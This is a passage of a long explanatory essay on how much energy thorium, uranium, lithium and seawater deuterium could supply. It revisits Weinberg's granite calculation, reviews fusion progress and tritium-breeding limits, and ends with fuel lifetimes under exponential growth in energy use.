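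Oak Ridge had more success with molten fluoride salts, which serve as both fuel and coolant and stay liquid at ordinary pressure. Its Molten Salt Reactor Experiment ran from 1965 to 1969 at 600–700 °C, according to Power Magazine's *China’s Molten Salt Reactor Reaches Thorium-Uranium Conversion Milestone*. It used uranium fuel and contained no thorium, so it tested the salt but not breeding. Oak Ridge then designed a full breeder, which nobody built. *The Thorium Molten Salt Reactor* reports that this breeder could have replaced its own fuel only with very efficient chemical processing of the salt during operation.

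*Antineutrino Monitoring of Thorium Reactors* (2015) describes such processing. Thorium absorbs neutrons in a blanket of salt around the core. The plant treats this salt with fluorine to remove the uranium, which goes into the core. It also extracts the protactinium and stores it away from neutrons until it has decayed to uranium-233. The paper's example, a 500-megawatt reactor, still makes less fissile material than it uses and needs regular additions of enriched uranium.

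The store of protactinium creates a weapons risk, because a state could divert it and collect enough uranium-233 for a bomb. The World Nuclear Association considers thorium fuel a poor source of weapons material, since it also contains uranium-232, whose decay products emit strong gamma rays. This radiation protects spent solid fuel well, but it is a weaker safeguard at a plant that separates protactinium, because most of the protactinium that becomes uranium-232 decays within days. Operators could remove that uranium and wait for the remaining protactinium-233 to decay into purer uranium-233.

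### The evidence that thorium can breed

The best evidence comes from a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, that was cooled by ordinary water. Between 1977 and 1982 it ran on a core of thorium and uranium-233, with movable fuel sections to control the reaction without absorbing many neutrons. It produced 60 megawatts of electricity. When engineers examined the fuel afterwards, they found 1.39% more fissile material than the core had started with.

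Shippingport therefore showed that a thorium reactor can breed with slow neutrons, though only just. At that rate, accumulating enough uranium-233 for a second core would take about 370 years. Nobody reprocessed the fuel, and losing 1.4% of the fissile material in reprocessing would have erased the gain. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a sceptical review, adds that the core contained uranium-233 from the start. A thorium industry would have to begin with uranium-235 or plutonium, so the experiment did not demonstrate the whole cycle.

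Several other power reactors have used thorium without breeding. The gas-cooled plants at Fort St Vrain in Colorado and Hamm-Uentrop in Germany mixed thorium with highly enriched uranium, which operators would not be allowed to use today. India has designed a 300-megawatt heavy-water reactor that would get about 75% of its power from thorium. India hoped to have it running by about 2022 but had not announced a site by 2020.

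China now has the only working molten-salt reactor that contains thorium. TMSR-LF1, a 2-megawatt experiment in the Gobi Desert, achieved its first chain reaction in October 2023 and reached full power in June 2024. Its operators added thorium in October 2024 and, according to Touran (2025), detected protactinium-233 on the 8th of that month. In November 2025 they announced that the reactor had turned thorium into uranium. Wu and Li report in *China becomes first to transmute thorium into uranium for nuclear fission* that the protactinium measurements were the evidence.

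The reactor is far from breeding. It holds about 50 kilograms of thorium and has a conversion ratio of about 0.1, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*. It makes about ten new fissile nuclei for every hundred it destroys, so it would produce less than 100 grams of uranium-233 in a year at full power. Its designers knew it was too small to breed and built it to test the salt, materials and chemistry. Power Magazine noted after the announcement that the institute had released no detailed data on the conversion.

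The reactor was running at full power in August 2026, Guo and Xu reported in *从零起步 他在“无人区”拓荒未来核能* (2026). Its operators had inserted 33 capsules of thorium fuel through a pipe more than ten metres long and were about to build a 10-megawatt research reactor next door. They hope to finish a 100-megawatt (thermal) demonstration reactor by around 2035. Jiang's *国之重器刚建成，一路“托底”的他却倒在书桌前* (2026), published in December, describes the present reactor as the completed first step of that plan. It also reports that fuel salt froze in a pipe during commissioning.

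### Weinberg's calculation

Weinberg wanted to know whether "burning the rocks" could support an industrial world after its good ores ran out. He took his figure for demand, about 40 TW of nuclear heat, from Brown, Bonner and Weir. He then estimated how much fuel the sea and crust contain and how long each supply would last at that rate.

| Fuel | Parts per million | Total mass (tonnes) | Energy (megawatt-days) | Duration at 40 TW |
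|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium in the sea | 33 | 6 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 17 billion years |
| Lithium-6 in the crust | 5 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 54 billion years |
| Uranium in the crust | 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 10 billion years |
| Thorium in the crust | 12 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 30 billion years |
| Uranium and thorium together | 16 | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 40 billion years |

By this estimate, uranium and thorium hold two and a half times as much energy as the deuterium in the sea. Weinberg concluded that fission fuel would last as long as fusion fuel, so fusion's advantage was cleaner waste.

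Such totals mean little if extracting the fuel takes more energy than it releases. Weinberg relied on work by Harrison Brown and the geologist Leon Silver, who found that acid could easily dissolve about 3 grams of uranium and thorium from each tonne of granite. Fissioning those 3 grams would release as much heat as burning 10 tonnes of coal. Brown and Silver estimated the energy needed to process a tonne of granite as follows.

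| Use of energy | Kilowatt-hours per tonne of granite |
|---|---|
| Quarrying, crushing and hauling | 7–9 |
| Making the acids | 10–25 |
| Pumping water and other direct uses | 1 |
| Hidden costs | 0.7–2.3 |
| Total | 19–37 |

A power station would burn 11–22 kilograms of coal to generate that much electricity, so the granite would return 450 to 900 times the energy spent on it. This assumes that breeders use all the uranium and thorium. Burning only the uranium-235 would yield about a three-hundredth as much, which Weinberg thought would hardly be worth the effort. By his figures, the granite would then return 1.5 to 3 times the energy spent on it, not counting the energy needed to build a reactor.

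Treating a tonne of granite would cost $1.00–2.25 in 1950s prices, or 30–80 cents per gram of fuel. Prices have risen about elevenfold since then, making the fuel cost roughly $3,300–8,800 per kilogram today. This would be easily affordable in a breeder reactor, adding about 0.1 cents or less to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. Weinberg also reported a private estimate of up to $3 a gram, which would add about 0.4 cents in today's prices. But Schneider and Gill expect seawater uranium to cost only $606 per kilogram, so a civilisation with breeders would probably extract uranium from seawater long before it mined granite for fuel.

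Weinberg worried more about the fuel needed to fill the reactors initially. A fast breeder fuelled entirely from granite would hold so much expensive material that solar power might compete with it. He suggested starting the reactors with fuel from cheaper ore and using granite only to replace the fuel they burned.

Supplying 40 TW would use about 40 tonnes of uranium and thorium a day. At 3 grams per tonne of rock, miners would have to process around 10 million tonnes of rock daily. The world was then mining 6 million tonnes of coal a day, so Weinberg judged the scale of the work to be about the same as that of existing coal mining.

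### The same calculation with modern figures

Weinberg's masses imply that the crust weighs 4.2 × 10¹⁹ tonnes, about as much as a layer of rock 30 kilometres thick around the whole planet. This estimate is too generous because the crust under the oceans is only about 7 kilometres thick and consists mostly of basalt, which contains very little uranium or thorium. The continental crust weighs about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ tonnes, half of Weinberg's figure.

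Modern estimates of how much fuel each tonne contains are also lower. Energy from Thorium's *Burning the Rocks?*, from a website that promotes thorium reactors, uses handbook values of 9.6 grams of thorium and 2.7 grams of uranium. At those concentrations the continents hold 2.0 × 10¹⁴ tonnes of thorium and 5.7 × 10¹³ tonnes of uranium, and complete fission would release

2.6 × 10²⁰ grams × 8 × 10¹⁰ joules per gram ≈ 2.1 × 10³¹ joules.

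Even this may be too high, because the handbook values fit the upper crust better than deeper rock. Geochemists' averages for the whole thickness of the continents are about 5.6 grams of thorium and 1.3 of uranium, which lowers the total to 1.2 × 10³¹ joules.

The sea's deuterium contains about 1.7 × 10³¹ joules, roughly the same as the thorium and uranium in the crust. Weinberg's comparison favoured the rocks mainly because he overestimated the mass of the crust. The lower average also leaves the crust with less than half the uranium Cohen assumed in his argument about rivers. His withdrawal rate of 6,500 tonnes a year would still use only a quarter of that smaller amount in a billion years.

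### How much could miners reach?

Only part of a continent's rock could practically be mined. Weinberg excluded rock under the sea, rock deeper than about 3 kilometres and granite buried under thick sediment. The top 3 kilometres of all the land on Earth weighs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ tonnes. The table applies his limits in turn, and also counts only the 3 grams per tonne that acid can easily remove. The last row assumes that only a tenth of this rock is suitable, because much of the land is poorer rock or lies under sediment, ice or cities.

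| What is counted | Uranium and thorium (tonnes) | Energy (joules) | Duration at 100 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental crust, handbook values | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 6.6 billion years |
| Continental crust, whole-thickness average | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 3.7 billion years |
| Top 3 km of land, handbook values | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 370 million years |
| Easily leached part of that | 3.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10²⁹ | 90 million years |
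| A tenth of the easily leached part | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 9 million years |

The last row is a guess, but it shows how much the total depends on what miners can reach. It is about 1/700 of the first row, but still 80 times the energy of all the uranium in the sea. The last three rows assume mining to a depth of three kilometres, which is very deep for mining on this scale. Today's largest open pits reach only about one kilometre, and stopping there would cut those three rows to a third.

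The lowest grade worth mining has less effect. Weinberg thought that rock with only 0.3 grams of recoverable fuel per tonne would still return some 20 times the energy spent on it, though his figures imply 45 to 90 times. Mining would use as much energy as the fuel supplied only at a grade below a hundredth of a gram per tonne. At 0.3 grams, however, miners would have to process ten times as much rock for the same power as at 3 grams.

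### Moving the rock

If each tonne of granite yielded 3 grams of uranium and thorium, supplying 100 TW would take about 13 billion tonnes of granite a year, somewhat more than the roughly 9 billion tonnes of coal the world now mines. That coal supplies a little over 5 TW, so a tonne of granite would produce about 13 times as much heat as an average tonne of coal. Supplying 1,000 TW would take 130 billion tonnes of granite a year, more than all the fuel, metal ore, sand, stone and crops that the world economy now extracts.

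Supplying 100 TW would require mining about 5 cubic kilometres of rock a year. If the pits were 100 metres deep, they would cover 50 square kilometres of new land each year, or an area the size of Wales every four centuries. Deeper pits would take less land. Crushed rock fills more space than solid rock, so some of the waste would have to stay in heaps even if operators refilled every pit.

The waste is a harder problem than the land. Leaching would leave most of the uranium and thorium in the rock, along with the radium that their decay produces. Each tonne would be hardly more radioactive than the original granite, but crushing lets radioactive radon gas escape more easily, and rain can wash out metals that solid rock holds in place. Operators would also have to neutralise billions of tonnes of acid-soaked rock every year. Brown and Silver's estimate includes the energy to make the acid,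 which is over half of their total, but has no separate entry for cleanup.

The energy figures come from the 1950s, and nobody has tested them at a working granite mine. But even if mining, leaching and clean-up together took ten times as much energy as estimated, breeders would still produce at least 45 times the energy used. The amount of rock and the damage from mining it are therefore more likely to limit fission than the energy needed to extract the fuel.

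A society that had used up its rich ores might already be processing ordinary rock for metals such as aluminium and iron, which make up about 80 and 50 kilograms of an average tonne of crust. Uranium and thorium could then be by-products, as thorium from titanium sands would be today, and extracting them would add much less waste and expense than mining the rock for them alone.

### What thorium adds

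Adding thorium to the uranium in ordinary rock multiplies the fuel supply by about four and a half. Energy from Thorium puts thorium's advantage over uranium at more than a thousandfold because it compares thorium in a breeder reactor with uranium in a once-through reactor. In a discussion under the article, a thorium supporter accepts that burning all the uranium in a fast reactor would yield about a quarter as much energy as the thorium.

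Known deposits hold similar amounts of the two fuels, with 6.4 million tonnes of thorium and 7.9 million tonnes of uranium. The sea's uranium could supply 100 TW for more than 100,000 years, so as long as people can collect it, thorium would mainly make the supply last longer rather than allow them to use much more power.

Thorium matters more as a fallback if fast breeders fail, because it can breed with slow neutrons. The evidence for this is still thin. Shippingport produced a small surplus of fissile fuel, and a Chinese reactor replaces a tenth of the fissile fuel it uses. Nearly all the uranium in the sea is uranium-238, and slow-neutron reactors can't breed enough plutonium to burn it. A civilisation that mastered only thorium breeding would therefore have to leave most of the energy in seawater uranium unused and rely on fuel it could mine.

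## How much energy could deuterium fusion supply, and what would have to work?

The deuterium in the sea holds about as much energy as all the uranium and thorium in the continents, and it can be extracted without crushing rock. But most of the fusion machines now under construction will fuse deuterium with tritium, which a power plant would have to make from lithium. Lithium is much scarcer than deuterium, so how much energy fusion could supply depends on whether people can learn to run a plant on deuterium alone.

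### How long would lithium last?

Sanjeevvijay, Munt and Iordanidis (2024), in *Nuclear Fusion*, calculate that the sea contains about 10,000 deuterium nuclei for every nucleus of lithium-6. D–T fusion uses up one of each per reaction, so the lithium would run out first.

Catling and colleagues estimate how long it would last if D–T fusion supplied 1,000 TW, about fifty times the world's present energy use. Known ores contain 89 million tonnes of lithium. If 7.5% of that is lithium-6, at 2.8 × 10¹¹ joules per gram, the ores would last about 60 years. Seawater has only 0.17 parts per million of lithium, but its lithium-6 adds up to some 18 billion tonnes, enough for about 160,000 years. (The paper also gives this mass as 1.8 × 10¹² kilograms, which is ten times too low, but the duration is based on the right figure.)

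Two small errors in this calculation roughly cancel. The 7.5% is a share of atoms, and lithium-6 atoms are lighter than average, so lithium-6 makes up only about 6.5% of lithium by weight. Correcting this shortens both durations by 13%. But splitting a lithium-6 nucleus also releases 4.8 MeV, which raises the heat from each D–T reaction from 17.6 to 22.4 MeV. With both corrections, the ores would last 65 years and seawater about 175,000 years.

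Leaving out the far more common lithium-7 could matter much more. A neutron with more than about 2.5 MeV of energy can break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. Neutrons from D–T fusion start with 14.1 MeV, which is enough. If plants could use every lithium atom, the supply would last about ten times as long.

| Lithium counted | Ores at 1,000 TW | Ores at 19 TW | Seawater at 1,000 TW | Seawater at 19 TW |
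|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-6, Catling and colleagues' method | 60 years | 3,100 years | 160,000 years | 8.4 million years |
| Lithium-6, corrected | 65 years | 3,500 years | 175,000 years | 9 million years |
| All lithium | 600 years | 32,000 years | 1.7 million years | 88 million years |

Real plants would probably get most of their tritium from lithium-6. Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* that slow neutrons react with lithium-6 about 3,000 times as readily as fast neutrons react with lithium-7. Many neutrons also drop below 2.5 MeV before they hit a lithium-7 nucleus. If lithium-7 supplied a third of the tritium, the same amount of lithium-6 would support 50% more fusion. Counting only lithium-6 therefore gives a somewhat low estimate, but it is about the right scale.

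The ores would run short sooner than these durations suggest, because a plant has to hold far more lithium than it burns. Ward and colleagues estimate that a plant producing a gigawatt of heat would burn about 100 kilograms of lithium-6 a year but need about 100 tonnes to fill the blanket around its reactor and a spare. Plants supplying 19 TW would hold 1.9 million tonnes of lithium-6, a third of the amount in known ores. Those ores don't contain enough to equip plants supplying 100 TW. This limit could rise, because prospectors keep finding lithium. The US Department of Energy put total known lithium at 98 million tons in 2023, up from 89 million a year earlier.

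In the near term, enriching the lithium may be harder than finding it. Most designs need lithium with 30–90% lithium-6, and the only method that has worked on an industrial scale uses mercury. Between 1953 and 1963, an American weapons plant used 11,000 tonnes of mercury to produce about 100 tonnes of lithium-6, enough for one one-gigawatt fusion plant. About a tenth of the mercury escaped, and the United States later banned the process. Ward and colleagues calculate that even at $5,000 per kilogram, a tenth of today's price for small quantities, lithium-6 would make up a quarter of the cost of building a plant. They suggest designing blankets that work with natural lithium, though nobody has shown that such blankets would make enough tritium.

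Extracting lithium from seawater would remove the limit set by ores. MacKay cites an estimate that extracting a gram would take 2.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while fusing it would return 2,300. Even if extraction took ten times as much energy, the return would be about 90 to 1. The sea's lithium-6 contains roughly 15 times as much energy as its uranium. D–T fusion would therefore power a civilisation for longer than breeder reactors running on uranium from seawater, but for far less time than fusing deuterium alone could.

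### Can a plant make enough tritium?

A D–T reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and that neutron has to produce a replacement tritium nucleus. Any neutron that escapes or is absorbed by steel leaves the fusion plant one tritium nucleus short. A fast breeder has more neutrons to spare, since plutonium releases well over two for each one it absorbs.

Designers make up for these losses with materials that release two neutrons after absorbing one fast neutron. The usual choices are beryllium and lead, and lithium-7 also helps, according to *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025), a proposal to use fusion neutrons to make gold. The *tritium breeding ratio*, the number of tritium nuclei made for each one burned, has to exceed 1 because 5.5% of any stored tritium decays each year, processing loses some, and new plants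 need a starting supply.

Estimates of the necessary margin differ. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, allow 5% for decay and losses, while Ward and colleagues put the requirement at about 20%. Several designs aim for a ratio of 1.1, a 10% margin.

Computer models suggest that this is possible, but with little margin. In *Optimization of Tritium Breeding Ratio in a DT and DD Submersion Tokamak* (2023), simulated blankets made from three lithium ceramics have breeding ratios between 0.97 and 1.00. One made of pure lithium reaches 1.11, but pure lithium is harder to use safely because it is chemically reactive. *Yinsen* (2026) describes a small reactor that reaches about 1.1 with 30% lithium-6, partly because its vanadium alloy absorbs few neutrons. Ward and colleagues report that each centimetre of steel between the fuel and the blanket lowers the ratio by 7–10%,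 so a slightly thicker wall could eliminate the surplus.

A fusion plant generating a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, by Rafelski and Steinmetz's figures. The world's commercial stock, nearly all of it from ageing heavy-water fission reactors, is only about 30 kilograms, enough to run the plant for ten weeks. Tritium costs $30,000–300,000 per gram, so a plant that produced 1% less tritium than it burned would have to spend $48–480 million a year to make up the difference, if that much were available to buy.

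Rafelski and Steinmetz think that capturing the neutrons' energy while breeding tritium is harder than scaling up today's fusion experiments. They favour reactions that release few neutrons, which may bias that judgement. But no fusion machine has yet made as much tritium as it burned, so the breeding ratios above are still predictions.

### How much deuterium is in the sea?

About one hydrogen atom in 6,420 is deuterium. A kilogram of water is 55.5 moles, so it contains 111 moles of hydrogen atoms, of which 0.0173 moles are deuterium. At 2.014 grams per mole, that is 0.0348 grams of deuterium, or about 35 grams per tonne of water. IAEA's *What is Deuterium?* gives 33 grams per cubic metre of seawater, slightly less partly because seawater contains salt.

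Catling and colleagues put the ocean's mass at 1.43 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, so it contains about 5 × 10¹³ tonnes of deuterium. With the slightly corrected yield of 3.45 × 10¹¹ joules per gram, the total energy is

5.0 × 10¹⁹ grams × 3.45 × 10¹¹ joules per gram ≈ 1.7 × 10³¹ joules.

Allowing for salt and using a slightly smaller ocean mass would lower this estimate to 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. Either way, the deuterium holds more than 40,000 times the energy of the sea's uranium and over 100 million times that of recoverable fossil fuels.

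Most of this energy comes from the later reactions in the chain, which burn the tritium and helium-3 that the first two produce.

| Reaction | Energy released | Energy carried by a neutron |
|---|---|---|
| D + D → T + p | 4.0 MeV | None |
| D + D → ³He + n | 3.3 MeV | 2.45 MeV |
| D + T → ⁴He + n | 17.6 MeV | 14.1 MeV |
| D + ³He → ⁴He + p | 18.4 MeV | None |

If each reaction happens once, six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 MeV, of which the two D–D reactions supply only 7.3 MeV. The energy available from the sea therefore depends on whether plants also burn the tritium and helium-3 those reactions produce.

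| What the plants burn | Joules per gram of deuterium | Total for the ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Deuterium, tritium and helium-3 | 3.45 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10³¹ joules |
| Deuterium and tritium | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10³¹ joules |
| Deuterium only | 0.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁰ joules |

Even the lowest total is nearly a thousand times the energy in the sea's lithium-6. Helium-3 is stable, so operators could store any they didn't burn for later use.

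### Why do the estimates run from millions to billions of years?

Published estimates of how long the sea's deuterium would last differ by a factor of many thousands. They start from almost the same amount of fuel, and nearly all the difference comes from the assumed rate of power use.

| Estimate | Assumed power | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| MacKay | 75,000 TW | 1 million years |
| Catling and colleagues | 1,000 TW of useful power, from 3,000 TW of heat | 185 million years |
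| Weinberg | 40 TW of heat | 17 billion years |
| Present energy use | 19 TW of heat | 28 billion years |

MacKay estimates that deuterium could supply 60 billion people with 30,000 kilowatt-hours each per day for a million years. That is more than 100 times the average American's consumption, and the total would be nearly half the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His figures for the amount of fuel imply that it would last about 7 million years at this rate, so a million years is a cautious estimate of the fuel supply, but not necessarily of how long the climate could withstand such energy use.

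Catling and colleagues conclude that deuterium would last about a thousand times as long as lithium-6. But they assume that power plants turn only a third of the heat from deuterium into useful energy, while they count all the heat from lithium. On an equal basis, deuterium would last about 3,000 times as long. If the 1,000 TW is thermal power, the deuterium would last 540 million years. At 100 TW it would last 5.4 billion years, which is longer than the Earth is likely to stay habitable.

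People could also collect deuterium quickly enough. Burning it completely at 100 TW would use about 9,200 tonnes a year, the amount in 270 million tonnes of seawater. Desalination plants already produce more than a hundred times that much fresh water each year. Breeders supplying the same power would need the uranium from about 45,000 times as much seawater as fusion would. Industry already separates deuterium from ordinary hydrogen to make heavy water, in which deuterium replaces the ordinary hydrogen, for some fission reactors. Canada's former plant at Bruce in Ontario could make about 1,600 tonnes of heavy water a year at its peak. About 30 plants of that size could supply enough deuterium for 100 TW, and about 300 could supply enough for 1,000 TW.

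### What heavy use would do to the ocean

Rivers bring new uranium to the sea but no significant new supply of deuterium, because their water mostly came from the sea. Fusion would gradually lower the ocean's ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen. Catling and colleagues propose that astronomers could look for this change on other planets as a sign of a long-lived civilisation.

The Big Bang left about 25 deuterium atoms for every million hydrogen atoms. Stars destroy deuterium, and the gas between nearby stars now has about 16 per million. Earth's ocean has 156 per million, because chemical reactions in very cold clouds concentrated deuterium in ice before the planets formed. People would have to remove 90% of the ocean's deuterium to bring it down to the level of the nearby gas. Catling and colleagues calculate that this would take about 167 million years at 1,000 TW of useful power. If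 the 1,000 TW were thermal power, it would take nearly 500 million years. A planet with 4% as much water would reach the same level in about 7 million years at 1,000 TW of useful power.

Catling and colleagues suppose that the low ratio would persist long after the civilisation had died out or moved away. They did not model whether water from the planet's interior would slowly restore the ratio, so it might not stay low for that long. In a simulation of a cloudless, Earth-like planet orbiting a small star, the James Webb Space Telescope might detect the absence of deuterium after watching the planet cross its star about 40 times.

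Deuterium would not be hard to collect even if 90% of it were gone. Plants supplying 1,000 TW of heat would then have to process about 27 billion tonnes of water a year, less than a thousandth of the flow of the world's rivers.

### Why is deuterium alone harder to burn?

Nuclei have to collide very fast to overcome their electrical repulsion, so fusion fuel must be extremely hot. At these temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. Physicists give plasma temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C.

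Between 10 and 20 keV, deuterium fuses with tritium 80 to 90 times as readily as with itself. D–T fusion is easier because the combined nucleus has an energy level close to the energy of the collision, which makes a reaction far more likely. Electrical repulsion does not explain the difference, because deuterium and tritium nuclei carry the same charge.

The plasma also has to heat itself faster than it loses energy. As electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off X-rays, which carry heat away. Rafelski and Steinmetz give this loss as roughly proportional to

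(density)² × √temperature.

Fusion heating and X-ray loss both grow with the square of density, so making the plasma denser does not help heating exceed the loss. But as the temperature rises from a low level, fusion heating increases much faster than the X-ray loss, and above a minimum temperature it exceeds it. Catling and colleagues put this ignition temperature at 4.3 keV for D–T and 35 keV for D–D, or about 50 million and 400 million °C. Real plasmas also lose heat in other ways. In a magnetic machine, electrons circling in the field radiate too, and this loss increases with temperature and field strength.

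Low power is another problem for D–D fusion. Magnets can withstand only a limited plasma pressure, and at a given pressure a hotter plasma has to be thinner. By standard reaction rates, a deuterium plasma at around 40 keV would release only about a fiftieth as much power per cubic metre as a D–T plasma at its best temperature, even if it burned all the tritium and helium-3 it produced. The pressure limit rises with the square of the magnetic field, and fusion power with the square of pressure, so a field about 2.7 times as strong could make up the difference. But a stronger field would also increase the radiation from the electrons.

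Burning the tritium and helium-3 inside the same plasma helps keep it hot. *Maximizing specific energy by breeding deuterium* (2019) reports that this "catalysed" cycle needs a lower temperature than a mixture of deuterium and helium-3, though it still performs much worse than D–T. Adding a little helium-3 at the start could also help heat a deuterium plasma, according to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024).

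In return, a deuterium plant would need no lithium blanket and might suffer less radiation damage. Neutrons from D–D reactions cause about a hundredth as much damage as those from D–T, according to *Concepts for a deuterium-deuterium fusion reactor* (2019). Much of this advantage disappears if the tritium produced by D–D reactions also fuses. The full chain then releases one 14.1 MeV neutron, the most damaging kind, for every 43 MeV of energy. A D–T plant with a lithium-6 blanket releases one for every 22 MeV, so the deuterium plant would still produce about half as many for the same heat. To avoid them, operators would have to remove the tritium before it fused.

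### What fusion machines have achieved

Researchers measure progress by *scientific gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists a best result of 4.13, achieved at the National Ignition Facility in California in April 2025. The facility uses lasers to compress a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium. It first achieved a gain above 1 in December 2022 and had done so eight times by May 2025.

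That proves that D–T fuel can release more energy than is put into it, but a power station needs a much larger gain. The lasers use about 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver roughly 2 megajoules to the target, so even the record shot released only about 3% as much energy as the lasers used. A power station would also have to fire several shots a second and turn the heat into electricity.

Machines that hold the plasma in a magnetic field have run for longer at lower gains. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England released 69 megajoules from D–T fuel in 2023, the most from any single fusion experiment in Wurzel and Hsu's survey, with a gain of 0.37. JET's best gain was about 0.67, in 1997, and no magnetic machine in the survey had reached 1. JET's 2021 and 2023 experiments aimed for long, steady operation rather than a record gain, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

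All of these gains are for D–T fuel. Some experiments use pure deuterium because it is easier to handle. One is Sandia National Laboratories' MagLIF, which compresses magnetised fuel. Wurzel and Hsu leave it out of their comparison of gains because it uses pure deuterium. Nobody has come close to getting a pure deuterium plasma to heat itself.

### What ITER and the companies plan

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnets. Its builders want it to produce ten times as much fusion power as is used to heat the plasma, but it won't generate electricity. Workers installed the seventh of nine sections of its core on 25–26 November 2026, and the last two are due by spring or the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*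 (2026). When they installed the sixth in July, the work was almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but that schedule is much later than the original one. Rafelski and Steinmetz report that ITER now expects to start using tritium in 2039, whereas earlier projections assumed 2036.

Private companies have promised faster results. In 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems was aiming for a gain above 1 in 2027 from SPARC, a compact D–T tokamak in Massachusetts. Helion, in Washington State, had the earliest target date for a power plant. It said that Orion, the 50-megawatt plant it is building, would supply electricity to Microsoft in 2028.

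Helion has since become more cautious. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion now promises only "initial operations" in 2028 on its website, and that a company director has ruled out full power that year. An executive said full power would come no earlier than 2029 or 2030. Helion has also changed its goal for Polaris, the prototype before Orion. It once expected Polaris to produce net electricity, meaning more than the machine uses, as soon as 2024. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* now describes the aim as turning some fusion energy into electricity, which a machine could do while still using far more electricity than it produced.

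Two plasma physicists doubt that the approach will work. Timothée Nicolas calculates that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's design requires the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, and Karl Lackner argues that they probably can't in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that each pulse is over before the nuclei cool. It publishes less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

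### Does anyone plan to run on deuterium alone?

Helion's long-term plan comes closest to using deuterium alone. Its machines would get most of their power from fusing deuterium with helium-3, but deuterium would be the only fuel supplied from outside. Hale explains how in *How to engineer a renewable deuterium–helium-3 fusion fuel cycle*. D–D reactions in the same machine would produce helium-3 and tritium in roughly equal amounts. Operators would use the helium-3 and store the tritium, which slowly decays into more helium-3. Until its machines can run on deuterium and helium-3, Helion also expects to use tritium as fuel.

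If the cycle worked, it would get nearly all the energy from deuterium, without lithium and with few 14.1 MeV neutrons. But it would require storing a very large amount of tritium. Six deuterium nuclei would release about 44 MeV and leave one tritium nucleus to decay, so a plant producing a gigawatt of heat would add about 22 kilograms of tritium to storage each year. Because a tritium atom lasts nearly 18 years on average, the plant's store would eventually level off at about 400 kilograms, more than ten times the world's present commercial stock. At 100 TW, all the plants together would store about 40,000 tonnes of tritium, a radioactive gas that is also useful in nuclear weapons.

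Burning the tritium at once would avoid this but would bring back the damaging neutrons. ITER and SPARC are D–T machines and would not test either option. *Concepts for a deuterium-deuterium fusion reactor* proposes plants that run on ordinary D–D reactions, but predicts that radiation damage would limit plants using its energy-conversion method to about 1 megawatt of fusion power, enough for a ship or a small community.

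## If energy use kept growing, would fuel or heat run out first?

If energy use stayed constant, the uranium in the sea would last more than half a million years and the deuterium for billions, but if use kept growing at historical rates, even the largest fuel stocks would last only centuries. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) calculates that world energy use grew by an average of 2.07% a year from 1965 to 2020, which doubles it every 33 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the average since about 1800 at roughly 2%. US energy use, including firewood, has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, according to Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math.

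### How long a stock lasts when use keeps growing

Suppose a civilisation now uses power *P*, and its use grows by a fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it uses *P*e^(gt). The total energy it has used by year *T* is the area under the curve of this growing rate, as the physicist Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, explains. That area is

(P/g)(e^(gT) − 1).

The fuel runs out when this total equals the stock *E*, so

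T = (1/g) ln(1 + gE/P).

A book review from the APS, the American Physical Society, gives Bartlett's name for *T*, the "exponential expiration time".

The sea's uranium would yield 3.6 × 10²⁶ joules if breeder reactors used all of it. At a constant 20 TW, slightly more than the world uses now, it would last *E/P* = 570,000 years. With 2.3% annual growth, *gE/P* is about 13,100, whose natural logarithm is 9.5. Dividing that by 0.023 gives a lifetime of 410 years. The table applies the same formula to the other stocks, also starting from 20 TW.

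| Fuel | Energy (joules) | No growth | 1% growth | 2.3% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable fossil fuels | 10²³ | 160 years | 95 years | 67 years | 58 years |
| Seawater uranium, once-through reactors | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 3,500 years | 360 years | 190 years | 155 years |
| Seawater uranium, breeders | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 570,000 years | 870 years | 410 years | 325 years |
| Thorium and uranium in rock that miners might reach | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 46 million years | 1,300 years | 600 years | 470 years |
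| All thorium and uranium in the continents | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 19 billion years | 1,910 years | 865 years | 670 years |
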